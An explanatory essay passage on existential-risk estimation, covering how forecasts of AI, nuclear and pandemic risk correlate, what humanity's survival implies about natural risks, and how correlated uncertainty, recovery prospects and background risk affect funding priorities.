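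The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear war and a hundred times for engineered pathogens. But each expert median comes from specialists in that risk, so the table can't show whether people who worry about one risk also worry about the others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that individual participants' forecasts of risk were "highly correlated across topics", though it gives no correlation coefficient. On average, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every source of risk.

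Part of the correlation may come from mixing experts with superforecasters. If experts give higher numbers for every risk, the forecasts will be correlated across the whole sample even if they are unrelated within each group. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts may have read the same authors. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

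Participants also received the same background material, which for AI included seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Every value on that list also appears among the AI entries in Aird's database. One participant suspected that many people had treated Ord's 10% as the pessimistic view and were reluctant to go higher.

Individual forecasts varied so widely that a tendency to give high or low numbers could by itself produce a strong correlation between estimates of different risks. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, the 95th percentile forecast for extinction from AI was about 489,000 times the 5th percentile. For nuclear war, the ratio was about 5,800. Both figures exclude forecasts of exactly zero.

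A separate survey of the public found that the form of the question can make just as large a difference. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in …" and saw examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had views on the subject. Any effect would probably have influenced a participant's answers about all the risks.

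### What correlated forecasts can mean

People may give high estimates for several risks because they are gloomy, or because they believe a shared factor raises all of them. For example, someone who thinks governments are incompetent should worry more about AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and may be right about governments. The forecasts look the same in both cases, so a correlation between forecasts does not show that the risks are linked.

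Uncorrelated forecasts would not show that the risks are independent either. Suppose every participant assumed that survivors would recover from a collapse. If they were wrong, their estimates of existential risk from both pandemics and nuclear war would be too low. Comparing participants' forecasts would not reveal the mistake, because they would all have made it.

Temperament probably matters most where there is little evidence. Astral Codex Ten points out that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about global warming and natural pandemics, for which there is plenty of past data, but disagreed about unprecedented events such as a global nuclear war or a takeover by AI.

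Later work on the tournament suggests that general pessimism is not the whole explanation. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. General pessimism should have affected both. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

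By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, so the forecasts could be checked for errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress on four tests of AI. Superforecasters had given the observed results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For instance, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

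However, the same people had been too optimistic about clean technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they shared errors within each subject, but they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate technological progress. The median forecast was also considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which means some individual errors cancelled out.

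Participants who did better on the 38 questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than the rest, so these results are of little help in deciding whose estimates of existential risk to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project in which 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI examined their disagreement in detail. The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points, and neither group changed its forecasts much. The organisers estimated that settling one of the most important short-term questions would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with medians of 30% and 40% that AI would have severe effects on humanity. Much of their disagreement therefore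 seems to be about how soon such harm could happen.

Changes in forecasts over time test more directly whether people connect the risks. Astral Codex Ten reports that between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023, forecasts of an AI catastrophe on the prediction site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15%, while forecasts of a global catastrophe from any cause rose from 30% to 38%. If we treat AI and all other causes as independent, the implied risk from the other causes rose only from about 26% to 27%. Forecasters apparently learned something about AI that hardly changed their views on other causes. The data cover only one year on one website, and different people may have answered the two questions, but they fit Moss's view that uncertainty about AI is mostly separate from uncertainty about other risks.

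When one group of forecasters gives higher estimates than another for several risks, our uncertainties about those risks should be correlated. If we trust the tournament's superforecasters and experts equally, we should average their medians, which gives 1.69% for extinction from AI and 0.31% for extinction from nuclear war. The correlation hardly changes the total of 2.0% but makes it much less certain, as with uncertainty about recovery. The total is 0.45% if the superforecasters are right and 3.5% if the experts are right. Adding more causes would not average out this disagreement, because the same group has the higher estimate for each of them.

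### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

Correlated answers can have a much larger effect when someone divides a single risk into steps and multiplies their probabilities. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 competition essay by Bates, uses a model in which an AI catastrophe requires six steps. For example, people must be able to build sufficiently capable AI, have strong incentives to do so, and find it hard to give the AI safe goals.

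Bates surveyed people about the probability of each step, then created artificial forecasts by drawing one answer per step at random, so a forecast might combine one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second. The average risk in these forecasts was about 9.6%.

A commenter suggested multiplying each person's own six answers, which should give about the same average as drawing each step separately if people's answers to the different steps were unrelated. Bates tried this and got an average of about 17.3%. The two averages would not have matched exactly in any case, because some answers were missing and the random draws skipped them. Even so, drawing the steps separately may have reduced the average by nearly half.

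For example, one person might think every step has a 90% probability, while another thinks every step has a 40% probability.

| Method | Calculation | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's own answers | (0.9⁶ + 0.4⁶) / 2 | 26.8% |
| Draw each step separately | 0.65⁶ | 7.5% |

The pessimist's own forecast is 53%, and the optimist's is 0.4%. A random draw takes all six answers from the pessimist only one time in 64, so it rarely produces a forecast as high as 53%. Most artificial forecasts combine high and low answers, and a few low answers make the product small.

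The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, not 9.6% or 17.3%. Bates had combined the forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. Using each person's own answers raised this figure only to about 2.3%. A geometric mean is much less sensitive to correlation because logarithms turn products into sums. In the example with two people, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 4.7% under both methods.

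The choice of average therefore determines how much the correlation matters. Another commenter argued for the ordinary mean because it gives the right betting odds for someone unsure which of several possible worlds is real. That seems correct if each person's answers describe a world we might live in. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean but thought the whole range of forecasts was more informative than any average.

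Whether 17.3% is a better estimate than 9.6% depends on why the answers were correlated. If pessimists gave six high answers only because they were gloomy, multiplying those answers compounds one error six times, and 17.3% is too high. If they expected AI to be unusually powerful, that would make several steps more likely at once, and the 9.6% from drawing the answers separately is too low.

There is some evidence of general optimism and pessimism. Bates found more correlations between the answers than chance would produce, and most were positive, though they were concentrated in one part of the model. Bates had expected some negative correlations, since an optimist might think that developers will wait to use AI until they know it is safe. But a survey can't establish how the steps are actually connected. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the layers of protection against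 an AI catastrophe are structurally related, so the risk is higher than it first seems to someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another.

### Humanity's survival as evidence about natural risks

Some evidence bears on many risks at once, so misreading it would distort all of them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, whose 2019 study supplied the extinction rates in Rodriguez's estimate of recovery, asked what our long survival implies about natural causes of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk from all natural causes together has a constant value μ, the chance of surviving that long is

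e^(−200,000 × μ)

| Annual risk from all natural causes | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 0.01% |

If the risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, our survival so far would have been extremely unlikely. This argument applies to asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of, since any of them could have killed our ancestors.

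Although this evidence limits the total, it does not by itself make our uncertainty about the separate causes correlated. If two causes have annual risks μ₁ and μ₂, the chance of surviving both for T years is

e^(−μ₁T) × e^(−μ₂T)

Each cause has its own factor, so our survival lowers the estimate for each. But if we considered the two risks independent beforehand, they remain independent afterwards.

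The main objection is that we could only have observed survival, whether the risk was high or low. If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to examine the record. Beard and colleagues call the resulting gap in the historical record an "anthropic shadow" and say that most estimates ignore it. They cite David Manheim, who concluded that such effects leave significant uncertainty about what we can infer about the present risk from past natural pandemics.

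One reply is that a high risk would still make it surprising for us to be here so late. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, a species like ours would last 14,000 years on average, and most observers would live early in their species' history. But this reply works only if people could have asked the question much earlier. If asking it requires writing and statistics, and these always take about 200,000 years to develop, every observer who asks will live as late as we do.

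A stronger reply uses evidence that does not depend on our own survival. Humans could exist whether or not most other mammals died out, and mammal species typically last about a million years. That implies an annual extinction risk of about one in a million, well below the limit of 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall also made this comparison and judged that survivorship bias was unlikely to change their limits. Smaller disasters and near misses provide evidence too, because they did not prevent us from existing. The catastrophe researcher Gordon Woo suggests studying how such events could have turned out worse.

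Anyone unsure about the objection should be unsure about all natural risks together. Suppose that, before considering our survival, we think asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are each equally likely to have an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million. If survival is good evidence, it practically rules out the higher value for both, and our estimate for each falls to about 0.01% per century. If survival is no evidence, our estimate for each stays at about 0.25% per century. So a single philosophical mistake could make both estimates wrong by a factor of 25, even if an asteroid impact has no effect on the chance of a volcanic eruption.

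We can learn almost nothing from our survival record about risks that people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and we would have had a 10% chance of surviving that long even with an annual extinction risk of 2.8%. At that rate, the risk over a century would be 94%, whereas the natural risk that gives the same 10% chance of survival to date is 0.11% per century. The record is even shorter for engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

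## What correlated uncertainty does to priorities

A person choosing between work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs to know which would lower total risk most, but not the exact total. Correlated uncertainty can change that comparison even when it hardly changes the total. Independent risks are the easiest case to start with, though even then the best choice isn't obvious.

### Dividing a budget among independent risks

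In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. They describe each risk by s, the probability of surviving it if nobody spends anything on it, and a, its "addressability", which is how much spending the whole budget on it would raise that probability. In their model, each dollar spent on a given risk raises the probability of surviving it by the same amount, and the goal is to maximize the product of the survival probabilities.

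The money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio s/a. If a fraction v of the budget goes to a risk, the chance of surviving it is s + av, and a little more money raises that chance by a proportion that depends on

a / (s + av) = 1 / (s/a + v)

Spending on a risk therefore makes further spending on it less worthwhile. Once its s/a + v has risen to match that of the next risk on the list, the remaining money should be split between them so that the two values stay equal. In this invented example, risk C gets nothing.

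| Risk | Chance of survival without spending | Increase if it gets the whole budget | s/a | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 points | 1 | 70% |
| B | 42% | 30 points | 1.4 | 30% |
| C | 90% | 9 points | 10 | 0% |

The chance of surviving all three is 7.6% without spending and 15.6% with the best allocation. An equal split gives 12.9%. Spending everything on B, where a dollar buys the most points, gives 13.0%.

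Elga and colleagues compare a project that raises the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4% to 9% with a project that raises the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%. The first is better, even though it adds only an eighth as many percentage points, because it multiplies humanity's overall chance of survival by 2.25 and the second only doubles it.

They then tested whether people make such choices well. Across three versions of an online experiment, 2,072 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each directed at a different catastrophe. Participants gave more to the risks that money could reduce easily, as they should. But they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In the first version, how easily money could reduce a risk influenced their choices about 80% as much as it should have, and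 the chance of survival only about 27% as much.

Explaining the problem differently did not help. One group read about the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another was also shown how many times higher the chance of surviving each disaster would be if the whole budget were spent on it. That nearly gives the answer, but this group did no better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk.

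The participants were members of the public, so officials might do better. The experiment also assumed that returns never diminish, which the researchers call unrealistic. If returns do diminish, spreading money around is less of a mistake. The survival probabilities were drawn at random between 1% and 99%, so many of the imaginary worlds were far more dangerous than most people think ours is.

Vasco Grilo made a similar point under Elga's forum post about the paper. In the post's example, humanity has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three catastrophes. Grilo thinks every real risk is below 10%, in which case we can add up the reductions and fund whatever removes the most risk per dollar.

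Elga answered with two more examples. If we have a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance raises the overall chance of survival 10% more than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the difference is about 24%. He agreed that the difference is modest for risks below 10%.

### When the work succeeds in the wrong worlds

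Now suppose the risks depend on shared unknowns. Let d_k be the amount by which some work lowers risk k, and S the probability of surviving all the other risks. In any one possible world, the work raises the chance of survival by d_k × S. If we are unsure about both quantities, the expected gain is

E[d_k × S] = E[d_k] × E[S] + Cov(d_k, S)

Moss's rule for choosing a career uses only the first term. The covariance is positive if the work achieves most in worlds where the other risks are low, and negative if it achieves most where they are high.

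The covariance can reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose risks A and B are each 10% in a good world and 90% in a bad world, and the two worlds are equally likely. One project lowers A by 2 percentage points in the good world only, and the other lowers B by 3 points in the bad world only.

| Project | Average reduction in its own risk | Gain in survival if we assume independence | True gain |
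|---|---|---|---|
| Work on A, effective in the good world | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Work on B, effective in the bad world | 1.5 points | 0.75 points | 0.15 points |

The independent rule ranks the work on B higher, but the work on A is six times as good. When the work on B prevents a catastrophe, it does so in a world where A will probably destroy humanity anyway.

The reversal disappears if the risks are small. Suppose both are 1% in the good world and 9% in the bad world, and each project achieves a tenth as much as before. Work on A then gains 0.099 points and work on B gains 0.137. In general, if the chance of surviving all the other risks is at least 80% in every world we take seriously, then S can change the relative value of two projects by a factor of at most 1.25, however the risks are correlated.

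The covariance in the rule is between how much the work reduces its target risk and the size of the other risks, so it can be zero even if the risks themselves are strongly correlated. For example, better hospital ventilation might lower pandemic risk by about the same amount however large the other risks are. With only two risks, the gain from such a project depends on the other risk only through its average size.

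Other work removes a fixed fraction of a risk, so it achieves most where that risk is high. If the second risk is high in the same worlds, the gain is smaller than it would be if the risks were independent. In the example with 10% and 90%, removing a tenth of either risk gains 0.9 percentage points instead of 2.5. With two risks, correlation reduces both gains by the same amount, so the larger risk is still the better target if the work would remove the same fraction of either.

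The speed of AI progress is a more realistic example. In an earlier illustration, the risk of AI takeover was 15% if advanced AI arrived early and 5% if it arrived late. Defences against viruses designed with AI might matter only if AI arrives early. The chance of avoiding takeover is then 85%, compared with 90% on average, so the independent rule overstates the value of these defences by about 6%. This error is far smaller than our uncertainty about how well the defences would work.

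### Comparing collapse with takeover

Uncertainty about recovery is different because it affects how bad a collapse would be. Lowering the chance of collapse by one percentage point lowers existential risk by 1 − r points, where r is the chance of recovery, while lowering the chance of a permanent AI takeover by one point lowers it by a full point.

| Chance of recovery | Existential risk avoided per point of collapse risk | Points of collapse risk worth one point of takeover risk |
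|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 points | 20 |
| 67.5% | 0.325 points | 3.1 |
| 40% | 0.6 points | 1.7 |

The optimist and the pessimist about recovery could agree on every other number and still choose different causes. If they could lower collapse risk by 5 percentage points or takeover risk by 1 percentage point for the same money, the optimist should work on takeover risk and the pessimist on collapse risk.

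Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be 95% or 40% should use the middle row. They should average the existential risk avoided rather than the exchange rates, because each point of collapse risk matters 12 times as much if r is 40% as it does if r is 95%. Averaging the exchange rates of 20 and 1.7 gives about 11, which makes preventing collapse look far less valuable than it is.

For someone who only wants to maximise the chance of survival, and who can neither learn more about recovery nor make it more likely, the average value of r is nearly all that matters. The spread around that average affects the choice only through r's covariance with other risks. In the earlier example with nuclear war, pandemics and AI, preventing a nuclear collapse helps most if recovery is hard, which is also when the pandemic risk is highest. This correlation lowers the expected gain from prevention by about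 1%.

### The value of learning about recovery

The spread matters much more if research could reduce it. Suppose a budget can lower either collapse risk by 4 points or takeover risk by 1 point. For simplicity, this calculation ignores the small chance that another catastrophe makes the success worthless.

| | Gain if r is 95% | Gain if r is 40% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on collapse | 0.2 points | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
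| Work on takeover | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Learn r first, then choose | 1 point | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |

Without more information, working on collapse is better. Knowing r would raise the expected gain from 1.3 to 1.7 points, because we could switch to working on takeover if recovery turned out to be easy. If results are proportional to spending, it would be worth spending up to 23% of the budget to find out.

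Real research would not settle the question. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, the expected gain is 1.48 points, a little under half the gain from certainty. A study that is right less than about 64% of the time is worthless for this decision, because collapse would remain the better priority even if the study found that recovery is easy.

Research on recovery has this value only if its results could change what someone does. If the budget could lower collapse risk by more than 20 points for each point it could lower takeover risk, spending it on collapse would be better for both values of r. If it could lower collapse risk by less than 1.7 points for each point of takeover risk, spending it on takeover would be better for both. The information is worth most when the two options seem about equally good before the research is done.

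Learning whether recovery is easy or hard can also be useless if a rebuilt civilisation might do worse than ours. Suppose it would have only 64% of our prospects, as in one of the earlier cases where scarce resources slowed it down. Lowering collapse risk by 4 points then avoids a loss equal to 1.6 points of existential risk if recovery is easy and 3.0 points if it is hard. Working on collapse is better either way, so a funder who thinks rebuilt civilisations would do badly has less reason to find out how likely recovery is before making this choice.

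Some questions about recovery look easy to make progress on because so few people have studied them. Geologists could estimate how much surface coal will remain in 2050 or 2100. Researchers could give inexperienced people a manual and some scrap metal and see whether they can make a working pump or generator. This experiment would test the assumption that survivors can learn practical skills from books, which matters after every kind of collapse, though it would not show whether an industrial revolution is likely.

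### Making recovery likelier

People can try to raise r instead of learning about it. Two common proposals are resilient foods and refuges. Resilient foods are those that people could produce after normal farming failed, such as seaweed or mushrooms during a nuclear winter. Refuges are shelters or isolated communities with the supplies, people and skills to survive a catastrophe and help rebuild.

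If r rises by x, existential risk falls by about x times the combined chance of collapse from all causes. In the earlier example that chance was 9% (5% from nuclear war and 4% from pandemics), so raising r by 10 points would lower existential risk by about 0.9 points. Achieving the same reduction by preventing collapse would require, on average, lowering the chance of collapse by about 2.8 points.

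Someone who builds refuges does not need to know which catastrophe will happen. If nuclear war turns out to be less likely than we thought and pandemics more likely, the money still does about as much good. But this is true only if r is the same after every collapse, and most actual measures help more after some collapses than others. Seaweed farms help when sunlight is blocked, but add little after a pandemic that leaves the fields intact. An isolated refuge may keep out a virus but still depend on imported fuel. Neither helps people rebuild if an AI has taken permanent control.

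Resilient foods may also prevent collapse. If a country can feed its people through a nuclear winter, its government and industry are more likely to keep working, so c falls as well as 1 − r. Resilient foods are therefore more valuable than they appear when the calculation includes only their effect on r. They also save people who would otherwise starve, whereas a refuge that only improves the chance of rebuilding may save very few.

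Prevention and resilience partly substitute for each other. If r is 40%, removing one percentage point of collapse risk avoids 0.6 points of existential risk. If resilience work raises r to 90%, the same prevention avoids only 0.1 points. Estimating the benefits of each separately and adding them therefore counts some of the benefit twice.

Some forms of prevention also create new dangers. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, which could also send one towards us if people used it for mining or warfare. He notes that even some writers who are very worried about existential risk oppose developing it. A store of seeds has no comparable military use, though governments that felt sure of surviving a war might be slightly more willing to risk war.

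The benefits of different measures may last for very different lengths of time. Muñoz Morán calls this duration persistence in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before another government repealed it, while a shield in space might protect Earth for thousands of years. Printed manuals stored in a dry place could last for centuries, but a refuge would need new people and supplies much sooner.

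### Spreading money across causes

Uncertainty about which cause matters most is usually not a good reason to fund several, if the goal is to maximise expected survival. If one option stays better on average, moving money to another lowers the expected gain. Splitting the money makes sense when returns diminish or the budget is large enough to change which risk is the best target. For example, if the first million dollars for refuges achieves much more than the tenth, some of the money should go elsewhere.

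Risk aversion may be another reason to split the budget. A risk-averse person would accept a lower average gain to make the result more predictable. Suppose a funder cares about the square root of the gain, so that going from 0 to 1 point matters as much as going from 1 to 4. With the earlier budget, the average square root is about 1.00 for either collapse or takeover alone and 1.04 for an equal split. This funder should split the money roughly in half, although the average gain falls from 1.3 to 1.15 points.

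This is risk aversion about what the funder achieves. Someone concerned with humanity's safety should ask how dangerous the world would be in each case. The next table applies the same budget to the earlier example of nuclear war, pandemics and AI, with the collapse money spent on preventing nuclear war.

| Use of the budget | Total risk if recovery is easy | Total risk if recovery is hard | Average |
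|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| Prevent collapse | 6.2% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Prevent takeover | 5.4% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Half on each | 5.8% | 9.4% | 7.6% |

Work on takeover does about as much good whether recovery from collapse is easy or hard, but it leaves humanity in danger if recovery is hard. Work on collapse helps most in that worst case, so a funder who wants to protect humanity against it should spend everything on collapse. A funder who wants to be sure of achieving something should give at least part of the money to work on takeover.

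If the only possible outcomes are survival and catastrophe, ordinary risk aversion does not change which option is best. However much better survival is than catastrophe, the best option is the one with the highest overall chance of survival. To prefer another option, a person must give extra weight to the less favourable estimate of the probabilities, or distinguish between better and worse futures. Both positions have defenders, but neither follows from risk aversion alone.

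Shared factors also determine which causes are worth combining. A funder who is worried about misjudging how hard it would be to recover from collapse gains little by splitting money between nuclear war and pandemics, since preventing either kind of collapse achieves the most if recovery is hard. Splitting the money between one of those and AI takeover protects against that mistake.

### Background risk in later centuries

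So far, we have assumed that survival is equally valuable in every world. But humanity may survive this century's catastrophes and then die out in the next. Thorstad argues that if such background risk is high, removing any one risk is worth much less than many people claim.

Thorstad's example in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model of a $250 billion programme that would remove 1% of biological existential risk. The model assumes that ten billion people will live on Earth for the next million years if no biological catastrophe happens. Thorstad adds a constant risk from all causes in each century and recalculates the cost of saving a year of life. The table gives the most favourable result for each of the model's three ways of estimating biological risk.

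| Biological risk per century | Original cost | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 20%, if the programme works only this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $0.25 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $30 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

(In the column for a total risk of 1%, the first row uses a biological risk of 1%, since biology can't account for more than the total.)

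With a 20% risk in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing a biological catastrophe protects only a short future. Thorstad compares the cost of biosecurity per year of life saved with about $100 for the best work on global health. Biosecurity is clearly cheaper than that in the original model, but mostly isn't if background risk is high.

Thorstad also notes that the length of the future and the risk of catastrophe are inversely correlated, because risky worlds have shorter futures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the two separately and multiply them. This would be valid if the two were independent, so Thorstad is too strict when he says it is valid only if the product never varies. But he is right that they are not independent, and multiplying separate estimates can therefore produce an enormous error.

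Suppose the total existential risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2% per century, and biology accounts for a tenth of it. A programme removes 1% of the biological risk in this century alone. If the total risk is 20%, the programme is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it protects is shorter. These effects cancel, so the programme adds 0.001 centuries to humanity's expected future in either case. Multiplying the average biological risk (1.01%) by the average length of the future (about 250 centuries) and then by 1% gives 0.0255 centuries, which is about 25 times too high.

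None of the earlier corrections to the total risk came close to a factor of 25. Correlation with other risks in the same period matters little when those risks are small, because the chance of surviving them is always close to 1. But the length of the future can differ by a factor of thousands between possible worlds. A fuller version of the rule would therefore multiply d_k and S by the value of the future in each world before averaging.

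*High risk, low reward* extends the argument from single risks to all existential risk. In its simplest model, every century is equally valuable and has the same risk r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth f times the value of one century, whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten times as much but protects a future about a tenth as long. Removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher.

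In these models, a high risk that never falls makes spending on preventing catastrophe less valuable, although people often cite high risk as a reason to spend more. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) presents this as an argument for optimism. More exactly, the case for the work depends on optimism about later centuries, and it can hold even if this century is dangerous.

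### If the danger is temporary

Many people who think existential risk is high today believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be much safer once it has learned to manage dangerous technology. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% per century for some time and then drops permanently. The results are in multiples of the value of one century.

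| Risk per century afterwards | If the danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Lowering existential risk in one century is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so lowering the risk in one of those centuries hardly helps.

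But preventing a catastrophe can be very valuable even if we aren't confident that the danger will pass. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes that there is a 10% chance that a state with almost no risk is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Together these make preventing a catastrophe about 100 times less valuable than if a safe future were guaranteed. If that future could contain trillions of times as many people as are alive now, a hundredth of its value is still huge.

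The table illustrates the same point. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. The work is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 160 in the second, so its expected value is about 16 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Someone who considers only the more likely case gets an answer about 160 times too low.

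In a forum reply, Thorstad agreed that even a one in a million chance of a sufficiently safe future would often be enough to give the work astronomical value. But he argued that a future where risk is low but occasionally rises again would be worth far less than one where it stays low forever. He added that other doubts, such as whether the future will be good, may each lower the value by another factor of ten, so he did not want to rely on a single decisive objection. He also mentioned Richard Pettigrew's argument that risk aversion counts against long shots at improving the distant future, and wondered whether risk aversion alone should outweigh a difference of 15 orders of magnitude.

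Thorstad also thinks that, without specific evidence, a sharp and permanent fall in risk deserves a probability of less than one in a million, which seems too low. One commenter on his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that existential risk must have been low for most of human history, so if it is high now, a return to a low level is not obviously stranger than staying high forever. Another replied that risk might rise and fall repeatedly, and that a short period of danger followed by lasting safety is only one of many possible patterns. The first commenter conceded that this was a serious gap in the argument but still saw no basis for probabilities as small as Thorstad's.

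Another commenter on that post argued that humanity becomes much harder to wipe out as it grows, provided that its parts survive or die independently. Settlements around several stars might meet that condition, but a single danger could still reach all of them, as it could the scattered survivors of a collapse.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a different reason to think the danger is temporary. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for that view, but doubts that it covers the largest risks. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered viruses come from new technology. The model also assumes that society spends its money in the best way, although countries have an incentive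 to leave the cost of global safety to others.

The probabilities in this debate are mostly guesses. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, puts the chance of securing humanity's long-term survival at 5%. When a reader asked in the discussion why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. Changing the figure to 0.5% would reduce the value of every way of preventing extinction this century by about a factor of ten.

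Background risk has limited bearing on which existential risks to prioritise. If civilisation is likely to end in 2300 whatever we do, preventing a pandemic this century and preventing an AI takeover this century both lose most of their value, but their ranking stays the same. Background risk matters much more for choosing between reducing existential risk and fighting malaria.

Correlated uncertainty can affect the ranking of causes if their benefits come at different times. In the comments on Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, David T applied this to asteroid monitoring. If advanced AI is likely to arrive in about three decades, and will then either destroy humanity or find better ways to protect it, telescopes built today are useful only until then, and very few dangerous asteroids arrive in any 30-year period. Trammell,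 another participant, had defended monitoring because its effects are unusually easy to estimate, but accepted that a high risk from AI was a reasonable objection.

The same reasoning applies to resilience. A refuge that takes 20 years to build is of little use to someone who expects AI to determine humanity's future in 15, while a stock of protective masks could help within a year. If AI is likely to take a century, both the refuge and research on whether the people inside could rebuild would have time to be useful.
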